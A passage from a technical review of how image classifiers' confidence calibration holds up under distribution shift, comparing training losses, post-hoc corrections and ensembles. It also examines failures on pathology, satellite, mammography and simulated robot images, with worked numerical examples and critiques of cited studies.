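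They used the same strengths throughout, λ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, chosen for good average calibration on clean images. A developer who has not seen the shifted images would be in the same position. They measured ECE and the Brier score.

For networks trained from scratch and left uncorrected, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Accuracy was similar for all five losses, so the improvement came from better confidence estimates. For fine-tuned foundation models, the combination was best on six tasks, but its calibration on clean images was often worse.

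Neither term alone was as consistent as the combination. The calculation above suggests one reason, since the two together hold confidence lower than either does alone. If that is the whole explanation, label smoothing with a larger λ should work equally well. Roschewitz and colleagues kept the strengths fixed, so their results do not show how much of the benefit came from combining the terms and how much from a stronger penalty.

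After post-hoc correction, no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy. This suggests that a developer who plans to correct the probabilities afterwards does not need a special loss.

Pretraining made a larger difference. The fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than the networks trained from scratch, whichever correction was used. This advantage does not come from size, because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, and a ViT-Base with DINOv2 pretraining was better calibrated than one without pretraining.

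### Post-hoc corrections beyond a single temperature

Temperature scaling has one parameter. Isotonic regression fits a step function from confidence to accuracy, required only to never decrease. Suppose five held-out images have confidences 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the network gets the first and third wrong. The outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means correct. The outcome falls from the second image to the third, so the method averages those two and returns calibrated confidences of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

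The fit can follow any increasing curve, but like a fitted temperature, it reflects only the images used to make it. Fitting each class separately can also change the predicted class. Roschewitz and colleagues found that this per-class version, combined with a form of temperature scaling, tended to reduce accuracy on both clean and shifted images.

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, give an example of a more flexible correction doing worse than a simpler one on some shifted data. They corrected a ResNet-152's confidence with either a single temperature or a spline (a smooth curve), both fitted to the same clean images. The spline had a lower ECE than the temperature on the mildest version of ImageNetV2 (1.3% versus 1.7%), but a higher one on ImageNet-Sketch (19.6% versus 15.8%).

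Two more recent methods choose a separate temperature for every image. Energy-based scaling, which Kim and Kwon proposed in 2024, starts from the energy of the logits:

F(z) = −ln( exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ) )

Softmax gives the logits (4, 2, 0) and (14, 12, 10) the same probabilities, but their energies are −4.1 and −14.1. The energy therefore retains the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The method fits one normal distribution to the energies of correctly classified images, and another to those of misclassified images together with a set of unrelated images. With P₁ and P₂ as the two densities and T₀ as the ordinary fitted temperature, the temperature for an image is

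T(z) = T₀ − θ₁ · P₁(F(z)) + θ₂ · P₂(F(z))

With positive weights θ₁ and θ₂, an image whose energy is typical of errors gets a higher temperature and so a lower confidence.

Density-aware calibration, introduced by Tomani and colleagues in 2023, adjusts the temperature for each image based on how far its internal features, at several layers, are from their nearest neighbours among known images. It can be added to most other corrections.

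Both methods had done well on synthetic corruptions. On the eight real tasks, density-aware calibration gave large gains on mammograms, made two of the other corrections worse on tissue slides and changed little on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays. The small effect on Living17 and Entity30 is unsurprising, because both test unseen subtypes. Su and colleagues found that the features of these subtypes lay slightly closer to a known class than those of seen ones, and a method based on distance cannot detect a shift that brings images closer to a known class.

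Energy-based scaling improved calibration under shift, but it used images that the other corrections did not. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave every method those images, its advantage disappeared.

### Adding unrelated images

For the unrelated images, Roschewitz and colleagues used the same set of surface texture photographs with animals, X-rays and mammograms. To include them in temperature scaling, they gave each texture image a uniform label, with probability 1/n for each of the n classes. They then added about one texture image for every ten images in the ordinary calibration set and fitted one temperature to the combined set.

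Using textures improved calibration under distribution shift for every post-hoc method tested, by both ECE and Brier score, whatever the training loss. Plain temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as energy-based scaling. The methods that used textures showed no statistically significant differences from one another or from networks trained with label smoothing and entropy regularisation without post-hoc correction.

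#### Detecting the shift or lowering all confidence

Adding texture images to the calibration set raises the fitted temperature. Suppose a two-class network has a difference of 3 between its logits on every image and classifies 90% of 1,000 calibration images correctly. The best temperature is 1.37, which lowers confidence to 0.90. If 100 texture images are added, each with the same logit difference and a label split evenly between the two classes, the predictions are correct for the equivalent of 950 images out of 1,100, and the best temperature rises to 1.63.

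If the network has an accuracy of 0.80 on shifted images but equally large logits, the result is:

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence, clean fit | Signed gap | Confidence, textures added | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| Shifted | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

The gain on shifted images equals the loss on clean ones. A single temperature is fitted only to the calibration set and stays fixed for later images, so it cannot adjust to a shift.

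The measurements are consistent with this account. Texture photographs helped on both Living17 and X-rays, although they resemble Living17 images far more. Calibration improved under shift but worsened on clean images in five tasks: Living17, Entity30, retina images, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Energy-based scaling can treat images differently, so it could have done better than a fixed temperature if energy reliably identified the shifted images, but it did not.

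Changing the number of texture images thus raises or lowers the classifier's confidence overall. Roschewitz and colleagues chose 10% after plotting clean and shifted ECE for different proportions, but the best proportion varied between datasets, and no such plot is available for a new shift. A useful control would be to raise the temperature by a fixed amount, without texture images, and see whether the results differ.

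Zou and colleagues had earlier shown that the fitted correction depends on how many calibration images the network gets wrong. They resampled an ImageNet calibration set to change the ratio of wrong to right predictions, which was originally 0.27. Corrections fitted at ratios far from 0.27 gave worse calibration on clean test images. A texture image belongs to none of the classes, so adding textures to the calibration set has much the same effect as adding misclassified images.

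### Calibrating an ensemble

Roschewitz and colleagues also formed ensembles by averaging the predictions of three randomly chosen networks. With every correction, the ensembles were better calibrated than their individual networks on both clean and shifted images. The improvement was clearer in the Brier score, which also reflects the ensembles' higher accuracy.

Scaling each member before averaging gave lower ECE under shift, while scaling the averaged prediction gave lower ECE on clean images for most tasks. An invented two-class example shows why. Its members are calibrated on clean images, and averaging them makes the ensemble more accurate but less confident. The last two columns give the ensemble's confidence.

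| Images | Accuracy | Members scaled first | Average scaled last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Shifted | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Scaling last removes the 5-point underconfidence on clean images by raising confidence on all images, which also increases overconfidence on shifted images from 6 to 10 points.

Texture images, which had helped single networks, often worsened the calibration of ensembles. They raised ECE under shift on retina images, mammograms and tissue slides, and harmed calibration on clean images even more. Averaging already lowers confidence, and lowering it again can make an ensemble underconfident, much as happens when Mixup is combined with ensembles. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but underconfidence would explain both results.

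Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend fitting an ordinary temperature for each member, without textures, and then averaging. This gave their best overall calibration when the members were fine-tuned foundation models, but it requires running three large networks on every image.

Without post-hoc correction, ensembles trained with label smoothing and entropy regularisation had lower errors on shifted data in every task than ensembles trained with cross-entropy. However, they often had higher ECEs on clean data, including on DomainNet and chest X-rays.

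### Using unlabelled target images

A developer who has images from the new setting, but no labels for them, can fit the correction to that setting. Zou and colleagues do this by blending two corrections. They fit one to the ordinary calibration set and the other to a hard subset with ten wrong predictions for each right one. The weight of the ordinary correction is

a = mean confidence on the new images / mean confidence on the calibration images

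For temperature scaling, the blended temperature T satisfies 1/T = a/T_easy + (1 − a)/T_hard. If T_easy is 1.2, T_hard is 3, and mean confidence drops from 0.80 to 0.60, then a is 0.75 and T is 1.41. On clean images a is close to 1, so their calibration hardly changes.

The table gives the ECE of a ResNet-152 in per cent. The ImageNetV2 images are the "matched frequency" version.

| Images | No correction | Temperature scaling | Blended temperatures |
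|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 17.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.6 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Unlike a temperature fitted with textures, this correction responds to the shift, but only to the extent that mean confidence changes. On the 25 ImageNet categories that Su and colleagues tested, a ResNet-50 lost 30 points of accuracy on unseen subtypes, but the weight a would still be 0.88. The method makes its smallest corrections when confidence doesn't drop, even if accuracy has fallen and a large correction is needed.

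#### Importance weighting

Importance weighting keeps the labelled source images but counts each according to how common such images are in the new setting. With p as the source distribution and q as the new one, the temperature minimises

Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · CE(softmax(zᵢ/T), yᵢ), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

In the earlier example of cats and dogs, dusk images were three times as common in winter and daylight images half as common, so their weights are 3 and 0.5. Applying these weights to the source images that have confidence 0.9 gives an accuracy of 0.775, the same as in winter.

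The method requires overlap, meaning that every kind of image in the new setting must occur in the source data. If only 10 of the 1,000 source images showed dusk, but 60% of the winter images did, each dusk image would have a weight of 60, and the ten together would carry 60% of the total weight. The estimate would then be about as noisy as one from 28 equally weighted images. If the source data had no dusk images, no set of weights could provide an estimate of accuracy at dusk.

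The distributions of photographs and pencil sketches barely overlap. The ratio q/p is also unknown for real images, so a developer has to estimate it, for example by training a second classifier to tell source images from new ones. The easier it is to tell them apart, the more extreme the weights become.

#### Calibration sets with estimated labels

Another approach is to build a labelled calibration set from the new images, using the network's own predictions as labels. This fails if the predictions are used directly, because the network's accuracy on those labels is always perfect, and temperature scaling therefore drives the temperature towards zero.

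PseudoCal, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this by blending pairs of new images as Mixup does. It estimates the unknown error rate from how often the network's prediction on a blend differs from its prediction on the dominant image. The resulting temperature is only as accurate as this estimate. If a network confidently labels sketches of huskies as cats, it may label the blends as cats too, and PseudoCal would then count the errors as correct predictions.

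#### The Expectation Consistency Loss

Importance weighting tries to match the whole distribution of images. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that calibration needs less. Under covariate shift, a network is as well calibrated on the target images as on the source images if and only if, at every level of confidence s,

average of P(Y = ŷ | X) over source images at s = average of P(Y = ŷ | X) over target images at s

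The images may look completely different, as long as those with equal confidence have the same average chance of being classified correctly. The daylight and dusk example fails this condition because predictions made with confidence 0.9 were correct less often in winter.

The loss penalises such differences. It sorts images into B bins by confidence and compares the two averages in each bin:

loss = Σⱼ wⱼ · | âⱼ(source) − âⱼ(target) |

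where wⱼ is the share of target images in bin j and âⱼ the estimated average. Dong and colleagues add this to the cross-entropy on labelled source images. Small training batches give biased estimates of the averages, so they carry running estimates from one batch to the next.

The weak point is the estimate of P(Y = ŷ | X) on unlabeled images, which comes from a second output layer that shares the network's features and learns only from source labels. Suppose predictions on sketches with confidence 0.9 are right 60% of the time, but the second layer also estimates their probability of being correct as 0.9. The loss in that bin is then zero, although the network is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The theorem applies only to the true probabilities, so it doesn't rule out this error.

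The tests used ImageNet-Sketch and PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each PACS style served in turn as the target. The table gives ECE in per cent. TransCal is based on importance weighting.

| Target and network | No correction | Temperature scaling | TransCal | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS photographs, ResNet-50 | 22.3 | 20.9 | 22.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
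| PACS art, ResNet-50 | 33.1 | 31.9 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| PACS cartoons, ResNet-50 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| PACS sketches, ResNet-50 | 23.1 | 23.4 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, ResNet-152 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 17.3 | 14.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, ViT-L | 55.8 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 15.7 | 12.9 |

Temperature scaling on source images barely reduced the error here, while the two methods on the right removed most of it. TransCal helped on only some targets, as one might expect if overlap is poor. The new loss beat PseudoCal by less than one point on PACS with this network, which is a small lead given that the standard deviations over ten runs were between 0.3 and 1 point.

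On ImageNet-Sketch, the new loss reduced the ECE of Dong and colleagues' ResNet-152 from 64.3% to 14.6%, but the size of that reduction reflects the starting network as much as the method. Zou and colleagues measured an ECE of 24.6% for the same architecture on the same dataset before any correction, and temperature scaling lowered it to 15.8%, close to the result with the new loss.

The new loss has a clearer advantage over PseudoCal in a still harder test, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. For a small network, LeNet-5, the ECE was 61.9% without correction, 52.4% with PseudoCal and 21.5% with the new loss. This is the largest lead in the comparison, but the remaining error is still too large for the confidence to be of much use.

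### Minimising entropy on test images

Some methods keep training the network as test images arrive. Because these images are unlabelled, the methods minimise the mean predictive entropy, often by adjusting only the normalisation layers. This reverses the sign of entropy regularisation, which encourages high entropy during training to restrain confidence.

The effect on a two-class prediction is easy to calculate. If the logits differ by d and the larger probability is p, the entropy changes with d at the rate

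dH/dd = −d · p(1 − p)

This is negative whenever one class leads, so lowering the entropy of a single prediction always widens the gap between its logits, whether the leading class is right or wrong. In the table, a group of images starts out calibrated, with confidence and accuracy both at 0.70. The gap then doubles twice, and no predicted class changes.

| Difference between logits | Entropy (nats) | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
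|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 1.69 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.70 | +0.14 |
| 3.39 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.70 | +0.27 |

The loss improves at each step although the predictions are no better. Real adaptation also changes the features and can correct some errors. If accuracy rose to 0.75 by the second row, the network would still be overconfident by 9 points. An underconfident network might benefit, since the first steps would close the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, but one cannot tell when to stop without labels. A temperature fitted before adaptation no longer applies afterwards.

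### Training on filtered images

Zhang and colleagues use no target images. They assume that shifts mainly alter fine detail, such as noise and texture, and that networks rely too heavily on it. In each pass through the data, they remove fine detail from a random share of the training images. To do this, they divide each selected image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, express each block as a sum of cosine waves, round the coefficients coarsely and reassemble the image.

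JPEG compression discards detail through the same rounding. It is one of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, so it is not new to a network trained this way.

Filtering alone made the networks underconfident on clean images. The second part of the method addresses this by computing two gradients at each step:

1. The main gradient g comes from a variant of focal loss on the mixture of filtered and unfiltered images.
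2. The calibration gradient c comes from a smooth version of ECE on the unfiltered images.
3. If g · c is negative, the main update would make calibration worse, so the method replaces g with g − (g · c / ‖c‖²) c.

For example, if g = (3, 1) and c = (−1, 1), then g · c is −2 and the corrected gradient is (2, 2), which is perpendicular to c. The update therefore leaves calibration on the unfiltered training images unchanged, to a first approximation.

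The table gives ECE in per cent with each part of the method alone and with both.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 11.5 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| Gradient correction only | 2.2 | 18.6 | 3.0 | 27.5 |
| Both | 0.7 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 10.5 |

On CIFAR-10 the full method is best on both clean and corrupted images, so the trade-off between them is not inevitable. Its confidence also seems to respond to the corruption. Accuracy fell by 20 points, from 95.0% to 75.2%, and mean confidence must have fallen by at least 12 points to produce these calibration errors. With gradient correction alone, accuracy fell by 21 points, but mean confidence fell by only about 4 points if the network was overconfident throughout.

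The benefit is less certain on real shifts. On Camelyon17, ECE fell from 12.2% with cross-entropy to 2.7% with the focal-loss variant alone. The full method reached 2.4% in the main comparison and 1.1% in a separate test of its parts, so most of the gain came from the loss. AugMix, which did well on corrupted CIFAR images, raised ECE on Camelyon17 to 17.0% and cut accuracy from 86.8% to 71.0%.

Results for pretrained transformers were mixed. On Camelyon17, the full method lowered a small ViT's ECE on the shifted slides from 16.3% to 10.1%, but its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 76.0%. The method lowered a small Swin transformer's ECE from 16.0% to 8.2% and raised its accuracy from 82.7% to 91.5%.

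## Where assumptions drawn from natural photographs fail

AugMix lowered calibration error on corrupted CIFAR photographs but raised it on tissue slides. Results can reverse like this when methods developed on everyday photographs rely on assumptions that don't hold for scans or satellite images. These assumptions concern object size, the labels of image crops, the use of synthetic corruptions and whether each image has one true label.

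### Size as a clue to the class

Multi-scale training relies on the assumption that an object's class does not depend on its size in the image. In a microscope image, each pixel covers a fixed width of tissue, so an object's size can help identify its class. Suppose two equally common types of cell look alike, except that one is 8 micrometres wide and the other 12. At half a micrometre per pixel, they span 16 and 24 pixels.

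Suppose the network's normal image size is 224 pixels, but a multi-scale sampler resizes the training images to anything from 128 to 320. Small cells then appear 9 to 23 pixels wide and large ones 14 to 34. A 16-pixel-wide cell could be either type, but it is small in 60% of cases because the widths of small cells fall within a narrower range. If the network cannot work out the scale from the surroundings, the best confidence it can assign to "small" is 0.60. At test time every image has the normal size, so every 16-pixel cell is small, and the network is right each time but underconfident by 40 percentage points.

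A new scanner can cause the opposite error. At 0.25 micrometres per pixel, the small cell spans 32 pixels, and a network trained at one fixed scale will probably classify it as large with high confidence. Resampling every image to the same physical pixel size prevents this if each image file records its original pixel size.

Satellite images raise the same problem. A strip three pixels wide measures 30 metres at 10 metres per pixel but 1.5 metres at half a metre per pixel, so it could be a motorway or a footpath. In *Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) applied the same motion blur, up to 21 pixels wide, to datasets with different pixel sizes, and they acknowledge that it covers different distances on the ground. They also left one collection of images at 4 metres per pixel out of their analysis, because buildings there span only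 a few pixels and 15 very different models scored within 0.03 of one another. They did not test changes of scale, so the claim that such changes harm calibration is still an inference from examples like the strip above.

### Crops that miss the lesion

A breast scan can be 4,000 pixels wide. Resizing it to 224 pixels shrinks a 40-pixel lesion to about two pixels, so developers often have to work with crops. Random resized crop keeps 54% of the image's area on average, so a tiny lesion at a random position falls outside about 46% of crops. Yun and colleagues estimated that only 8% of crops from ImageNet photographs miss the labelled object.

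Every crop of a diseased scan is labeled "diseased", even if the crop contains no lesion. If diseased and healthy scans are equally common, 46 of every 146 lesion-free crops come from diseased scans, so the best prediction for a lesion-free crop is a 32% probability of disease. A network that applies this prediction to whole scans will classify healthy ones as healthy with confidence 0.68. If it never misses a visible lesion, these classifications are all correct and the network is underconfident by 32 points.

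#### Melanoma patches

Even a crop that shows the lesion may not show enough of it. In *Patch Selection for Melanoma Classification*, Lachaud, Conde-Cespedes and Trocan (2022) cut square patches from inside lesion outlines drawn by experts. They trained ResNet-50s to classify each patch as benign or malignant, then labelled each image by a majority vote of its patches.

Two ways of choosing patches were compared. One used the entropy of the grey levels, which is high for varied textures and is unrelated to predictive entropy. The other measured how much a patch differed from the rest of the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

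| Patch width (pixels) | Share of patches kept | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy | Most different from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 15% | 46.2 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| 128 | 30% | 39.6 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| 256 | 15% | 25.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| 256 | 30% | 52.7 | 71.0 | 57.2 |

Classification from 128-pixel patches was no better than guessing, even when more patches were kept. Lachaud and colleagues conclude that patches this small contain too little information to judge a lesion. The best result, 71%, equals what earlier researchers achieved with the whole lesion region.

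The accuracies near 25% suggest a problem with the experiment. Lachaud and colleagues selected equal numbers of benign and malignant images, so guessing should give about 50%, and reversing the classifier's answers would give about 75%. Lesions too small for a 256-pixel patch drop out, which may have left the classes unbalanced. The table therefore illustrates the problem with small crops but is weak evidence for any particular selection rule.

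The study measured accuracy and training time, not calibration. But a two-class network that is right half the time is overconfident if its mean confidence is above 0.5, and a network that has memorised its training patches is unlikely to have a mean confidence as low as 0.5.

#### Patches without a valid label

A newer study, *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026), did measure confidence on patches that lack a valid label. It tested a terrain classifier for search-and-rescue robots, a brain-inspired design called BCPNN that assigns patches of 64 × 64 pixels to ground, grass, gravel or wood. The main results cover only patches in which one labelled terrain fills at least 80% of the area.

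Adding the patches that have no labelled terrain raised the ECE on simulated images from 0.385 to 0.563 and lowered accuracy from 60% to 43%. If the classifier was overconfident throughout, these figures imply a mean confidence of about 0.99 on the added patches, nearly all of which counted as errors. Some of them may have been counted unfairly, since the classifier can also predict "background" but the reference labels contain no such class.

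Cropping can also make a measure of uncertainty less reliable, even when the object stays in view. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) measures a drone detector's uncertainty using vacuity, which is high when the network has found little evidence for any class. Vacuity separated right from wrong detections with a score of 0.96 over all detections (0.5 is chance), but only 0.71 on crops of the detected objects. The loss of context may not explain the whole drop, because the full set may have been easier, for example if it contained many obvious false alarms.

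### Corruptions and real changes of scanner

A standard corruption alters a finished photograph, for example by blurring it, but real shifts often work differently. Laboratories dye tissue before scanning it, so a different stain changes the colour of some parts more than others. A new scanner can alter both colour and sharpness. In satellite images, winter leaves trees and fields bare, which changes the scene without blurring the image.

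*RSPDBench* (2026) criticises an earlier satellite benchmark because its corruption severities, modelled on ImageNet-C, do not match any sensor's specifications. It also notes that benchmarks of real shifts usually vary several things at once, which makes a failure hard to trace to its cause. EarthShift, for example, pairs datasets from different regions, sensors, periods and data sources, according to *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026). Lehmann and colleagues report that eight satellite models lost roughly 15 to 20% of their performance on EarthShift's shifted data, but the benchmark does not measure calibration.

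#### The same slide on two scanners

Pathologists can isolate a scanner's effect by digitising the same glass slide on several scanners. The tissue and its correct label stay the same, so any change in the prediction comes from the scanner. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, examined 14 models under scanner shifts. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) summarises a controlled study of this kind, in which calibration varied with the scanner even though the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, stayed largely stable. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining reliably predicted robustness.

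A shift can make a classifier miscalibrated without changing how it ranks images. Suppose a new scanner adds 1 to the classifier's log-odds of cancer for every slide. The order of the slides does not change, but a predicted probability of 0.50 becomes 0.73. Temperature scaling cannot correct this because it divides the log-odds by a constant, when the correction is to subtract 1. Estimating that offset requires some information from the new scanner, preferably labelled slides.

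A few labelled images from a new site can help a lot. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) found that sensitivity to the site can make predictions substantially worse, and that adding even a small share of training images from the target site quickly improved them. The study covered only two sites.

#### Transfer between hospitals

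Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, measured calibration on tissue images for eight image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features. Koyun froze the encoders and trained only a logistic regression on those features, using 1 to 100% of the available labels. In one part of the study, Koyun trained classifiers on data from one of the five hospitals in Camelyon17 and tested them on tumour patches from another. The 20 resulting pairs of hospitals differ in scanner, stain and patients but share one definition of a tumour.

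More training labels improved calibration at the new hospital in most cases, but worsened it in other transfers, such as from colon polyps to lymph nodes. In that transfer, the ECE of four large encoders rose from about 0.23 to between 0.44 and 0.49 as the share of source labels grew from 1 to 100%. Across all transfers, the outcome depended on how well the classifier ranked target images. Extra labels raised the ECE in 86 to 88% of cases where the target AUC was below about 0.85, but in only 1 to 8% of cases where it was higher. More labels increase a classifier's confidence in the patterns it has learned, which helps only if those patterns still hold at the target. In the polyp example, the definition of a positive case changes as well as the images.

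On test images from the same source as the training data, the classifiers were underconfident in 252 of 288 combinations of encoder, dataset and label share. Fitting a temperature to an underconfident classifier raises its confidence, which Koyun found harmful when the classifier transferred badly. Temperature scaling harmed EVA through the same mechanism.

The underconfidence may have more to do with the logistic regression than with tissue. Koyun scaled all feature vectors to length 1 and kept the penalty on large weights fixed, and both choices limit the size of the logits. When Koyun changed the penalty, the encoders' ranking by AUC stayed much the same, but their ranking by ECE was almost unrelated to the original. A hospital should therefore not choose an encoder by its ECE in a benchmark that uses a different final layer.

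### Models pretrained on satellite images

Lehmann and colleagues tested whether pretraining an encoder on satellite images helps detect when such an image is unreliable. They compared 16 frozen encoders: eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on natural photographs (mostly ImageNet) and one with random, untrained filters. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder for four image collections with 10 to 45 classes, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities.

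The table gives the mean ECE of the two pretrained groups. Accuracy is the average over all 16 encoders.

| Test images | Accuracy | ECE, satellite pretraining | ECE, natural-image pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
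| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The two groups of encoders are equally well calibrated on clean images, but the satellite group has higher calibration error under every corruption at every severity. The signed gap shows that nearly all the models became overconfident. The extra colour bands that some satellite encoders use do not explain the difference between the groups, because it remains on the two collections where every encoder received ordinary colour images. On those collections, the ECE under cloud at severity 3 was 0.44 for the satellite group and 0.25 for the other.

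Calibration on clean images was also a poor basis for choosing an encoder. The rank correlation between the encoders' ECE on clean images and their ECE under cloud at severity 3 was only 0.07.

#### Features that barely move

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' features respond too little to image corruption. On a scale where 1 means the arrangement of images in feature space is unchanged, the satellite encoders scored 0.82 under corruption and the natural-image encoders 0.61. If the features hardly change, the linear classifier's confidence hardly changes either. Su and colleagues saw something similar with unseen subtypes.

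The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Panopticon, a satellite encoder designed to work with any sensor, had similarly stable features (0.79) but the smallest share of confident errors among badly displaced images. The groups also overlap, since under cloud at severity 3 Panopticon's ECE was 0.23, lower than the 0.30 of a ResNet-18 pretrained on natural images.

The groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. Pretraining on natural images often includes blurred and recoloured copies, so motion blur may be closer to what those encoders were trained on. Satellite pretraining relies more on cropping, flipping and hiding parts of the image. A fair test would train the same architecture with the same recipe on each kind of image separately.

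Results for the most severe corruptions are also hard to interpret. At severity 5, cloud covers the whole scene, so even a perfect classifier could do little better than guess. The models' confidence does not reflect that these images are useless, but a simple cloud detector could remove them beforehand. The motion-blur results are more informative for everyday use, because the models still classify half to two thirds of the images correctly.

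#### Attempts at correction

Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature to 400 clean images for each encoder and dataset. Under cloud at severity 3, this raised the satellite group's ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 and the natural-image group's from 0.241 to 0.251. Averaging five linear classifiers per encoder helped somewhat but left large errors.

Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the classifier itself, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but raised it from 0.036 to 0.108 on clean images. Adding texture images to temperature scaling caused a similar increase in ECE on clean images.

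All these results are for frozen encoders. Fine-tuning the whole network could change them, and Lehmann and colleagues did not test it.

### From simulated to real images

Simulation makes labelled images for robots easy to produce, but a correction fitted in simulation may not work on real photographs. Argüello Ron and colleagues compared rendered images of a disaster-training arena with photographs taken after it was built. They tested the BCPNN terrain classifier and a YOLO model, which outlines objects and surfaces and labels only the pixels where its confidence passes a threshold. They fitted each temperature on simulated images. The table gives ECE before and after scaling.

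| Model and images | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCPNN, simulated | 0.604 | 0.385 | 0.055 |
| BCPNN, real | 0.581 | 0.403 | 0.067 |
| YOLO, simulated | 0.540 | 0.448 | 0.201 |
| YOLO, real | 0.985 | 0.035 | 0.642 |

Temperature scaling raised YOLO's ECE on real images 18-fold. The model was badly overconfident in simulation, so the temperature fitted there was very high, at 19. On the real images, before scaling, the model was right on 98.5% of the evaluated pixels, with confidence close to 1. Scaling cut its mean confidence to about 0.34, making it severely underconfident.

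The ECE of 0.035 before scaling does not show good calibration across the whole scene, because it covers only the pixels that YOLO labelled. These made up 6% of the pixels in the simulated images and 1% in the photographs.

BCPNN was overconfident in both settings, so the temperature from simulation also worked on the photographs. Its ECE before scaling was 0.018 higher on the photographs, but this may be due to chance. When Argüello Ron and colleagues resampled patches as if they were independent, the 95% interval for the increase ran from +0.005 to +0.032. But the 11,413 real patches come from only 72 photographs, and resampling whole photographs gave a wider interval, from −0.022 to +0.059, which includes zero.

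The drone detector in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* shows a much smaller effect. Its fitted temperature of 0.63 raised confidence, and its ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.058. A large temperature is therefore a warning, because the further the correction moves the probabilities, the more harm it can do if the new images do not need it.

### Medical images and network design

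Hekler and colleagues found underconfident newer models on ImageNet, then checked whether their results carried over to medicine. They used four collections:

- 780 breast ultrasound images, benign or malignant;
- 5,586 chest X-rays of children, with or without pneumonia;
- 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions, in seven classes;
- 109,309 cross-sectional scans of the retina, in four classes.

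One study tested a ResNet, a ConvNeXt, a ViT and a BEiT, all pretrained on ImageNet, on four image collections. For each collection, it trained a new last layer and then fine-tuned the whole network. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four collections, regardless of model generation.

Temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable corrections, although isotonic regression and splines had done better on ImageNet. All the corrections helped less on the ultrasound, X-ray and retinal images than on the skin images.

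The study also tested distribution shift on the skin images, using 15 synthetic corruptions at five severities. Some imitated clinical problems, such as black corners or writing on the image. Unlike on ImageNet, calibration error rose with classification error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's calibration error rose least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest error overall.

#### Do convolutions explain it?

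Hekler and colleagues say convolutional networks have this advantage because they detect patterns at several scales, transfer edge and texture detectors from ImageNet, and favour local patterns, which suits standardised medical images. Transformers, which cut the image into patches, may transfer less well.

All three properties could explain higher accuracy, but none explains why confidence should match accuracy better. Calibration may improve simply because the network makes fewer errors, since a more accurate network is less overconfident at the same mean confidence.

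The small number of ultrasound images adds further doubt. If a fifth of them served as the test set, each of 15 bins would hold about ten images, and a perfectly calibrated network with 90% accuracy would have an expected ECE of about 0.07 by chance. This is less of a problem for the larger collections, and the same ranking on all four is more convincing than any one result. But with only two networks of each type, other differences in design or pretraining could also explain the pattern.

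Small calibration sets may also explain why the simplest correction was the most reliable. A single temperature is hard to overfit, while a spline or a step function can fit noise in a few dozen images. If so, the cause is sample size, and the same would hold for a small set of natural photographs.

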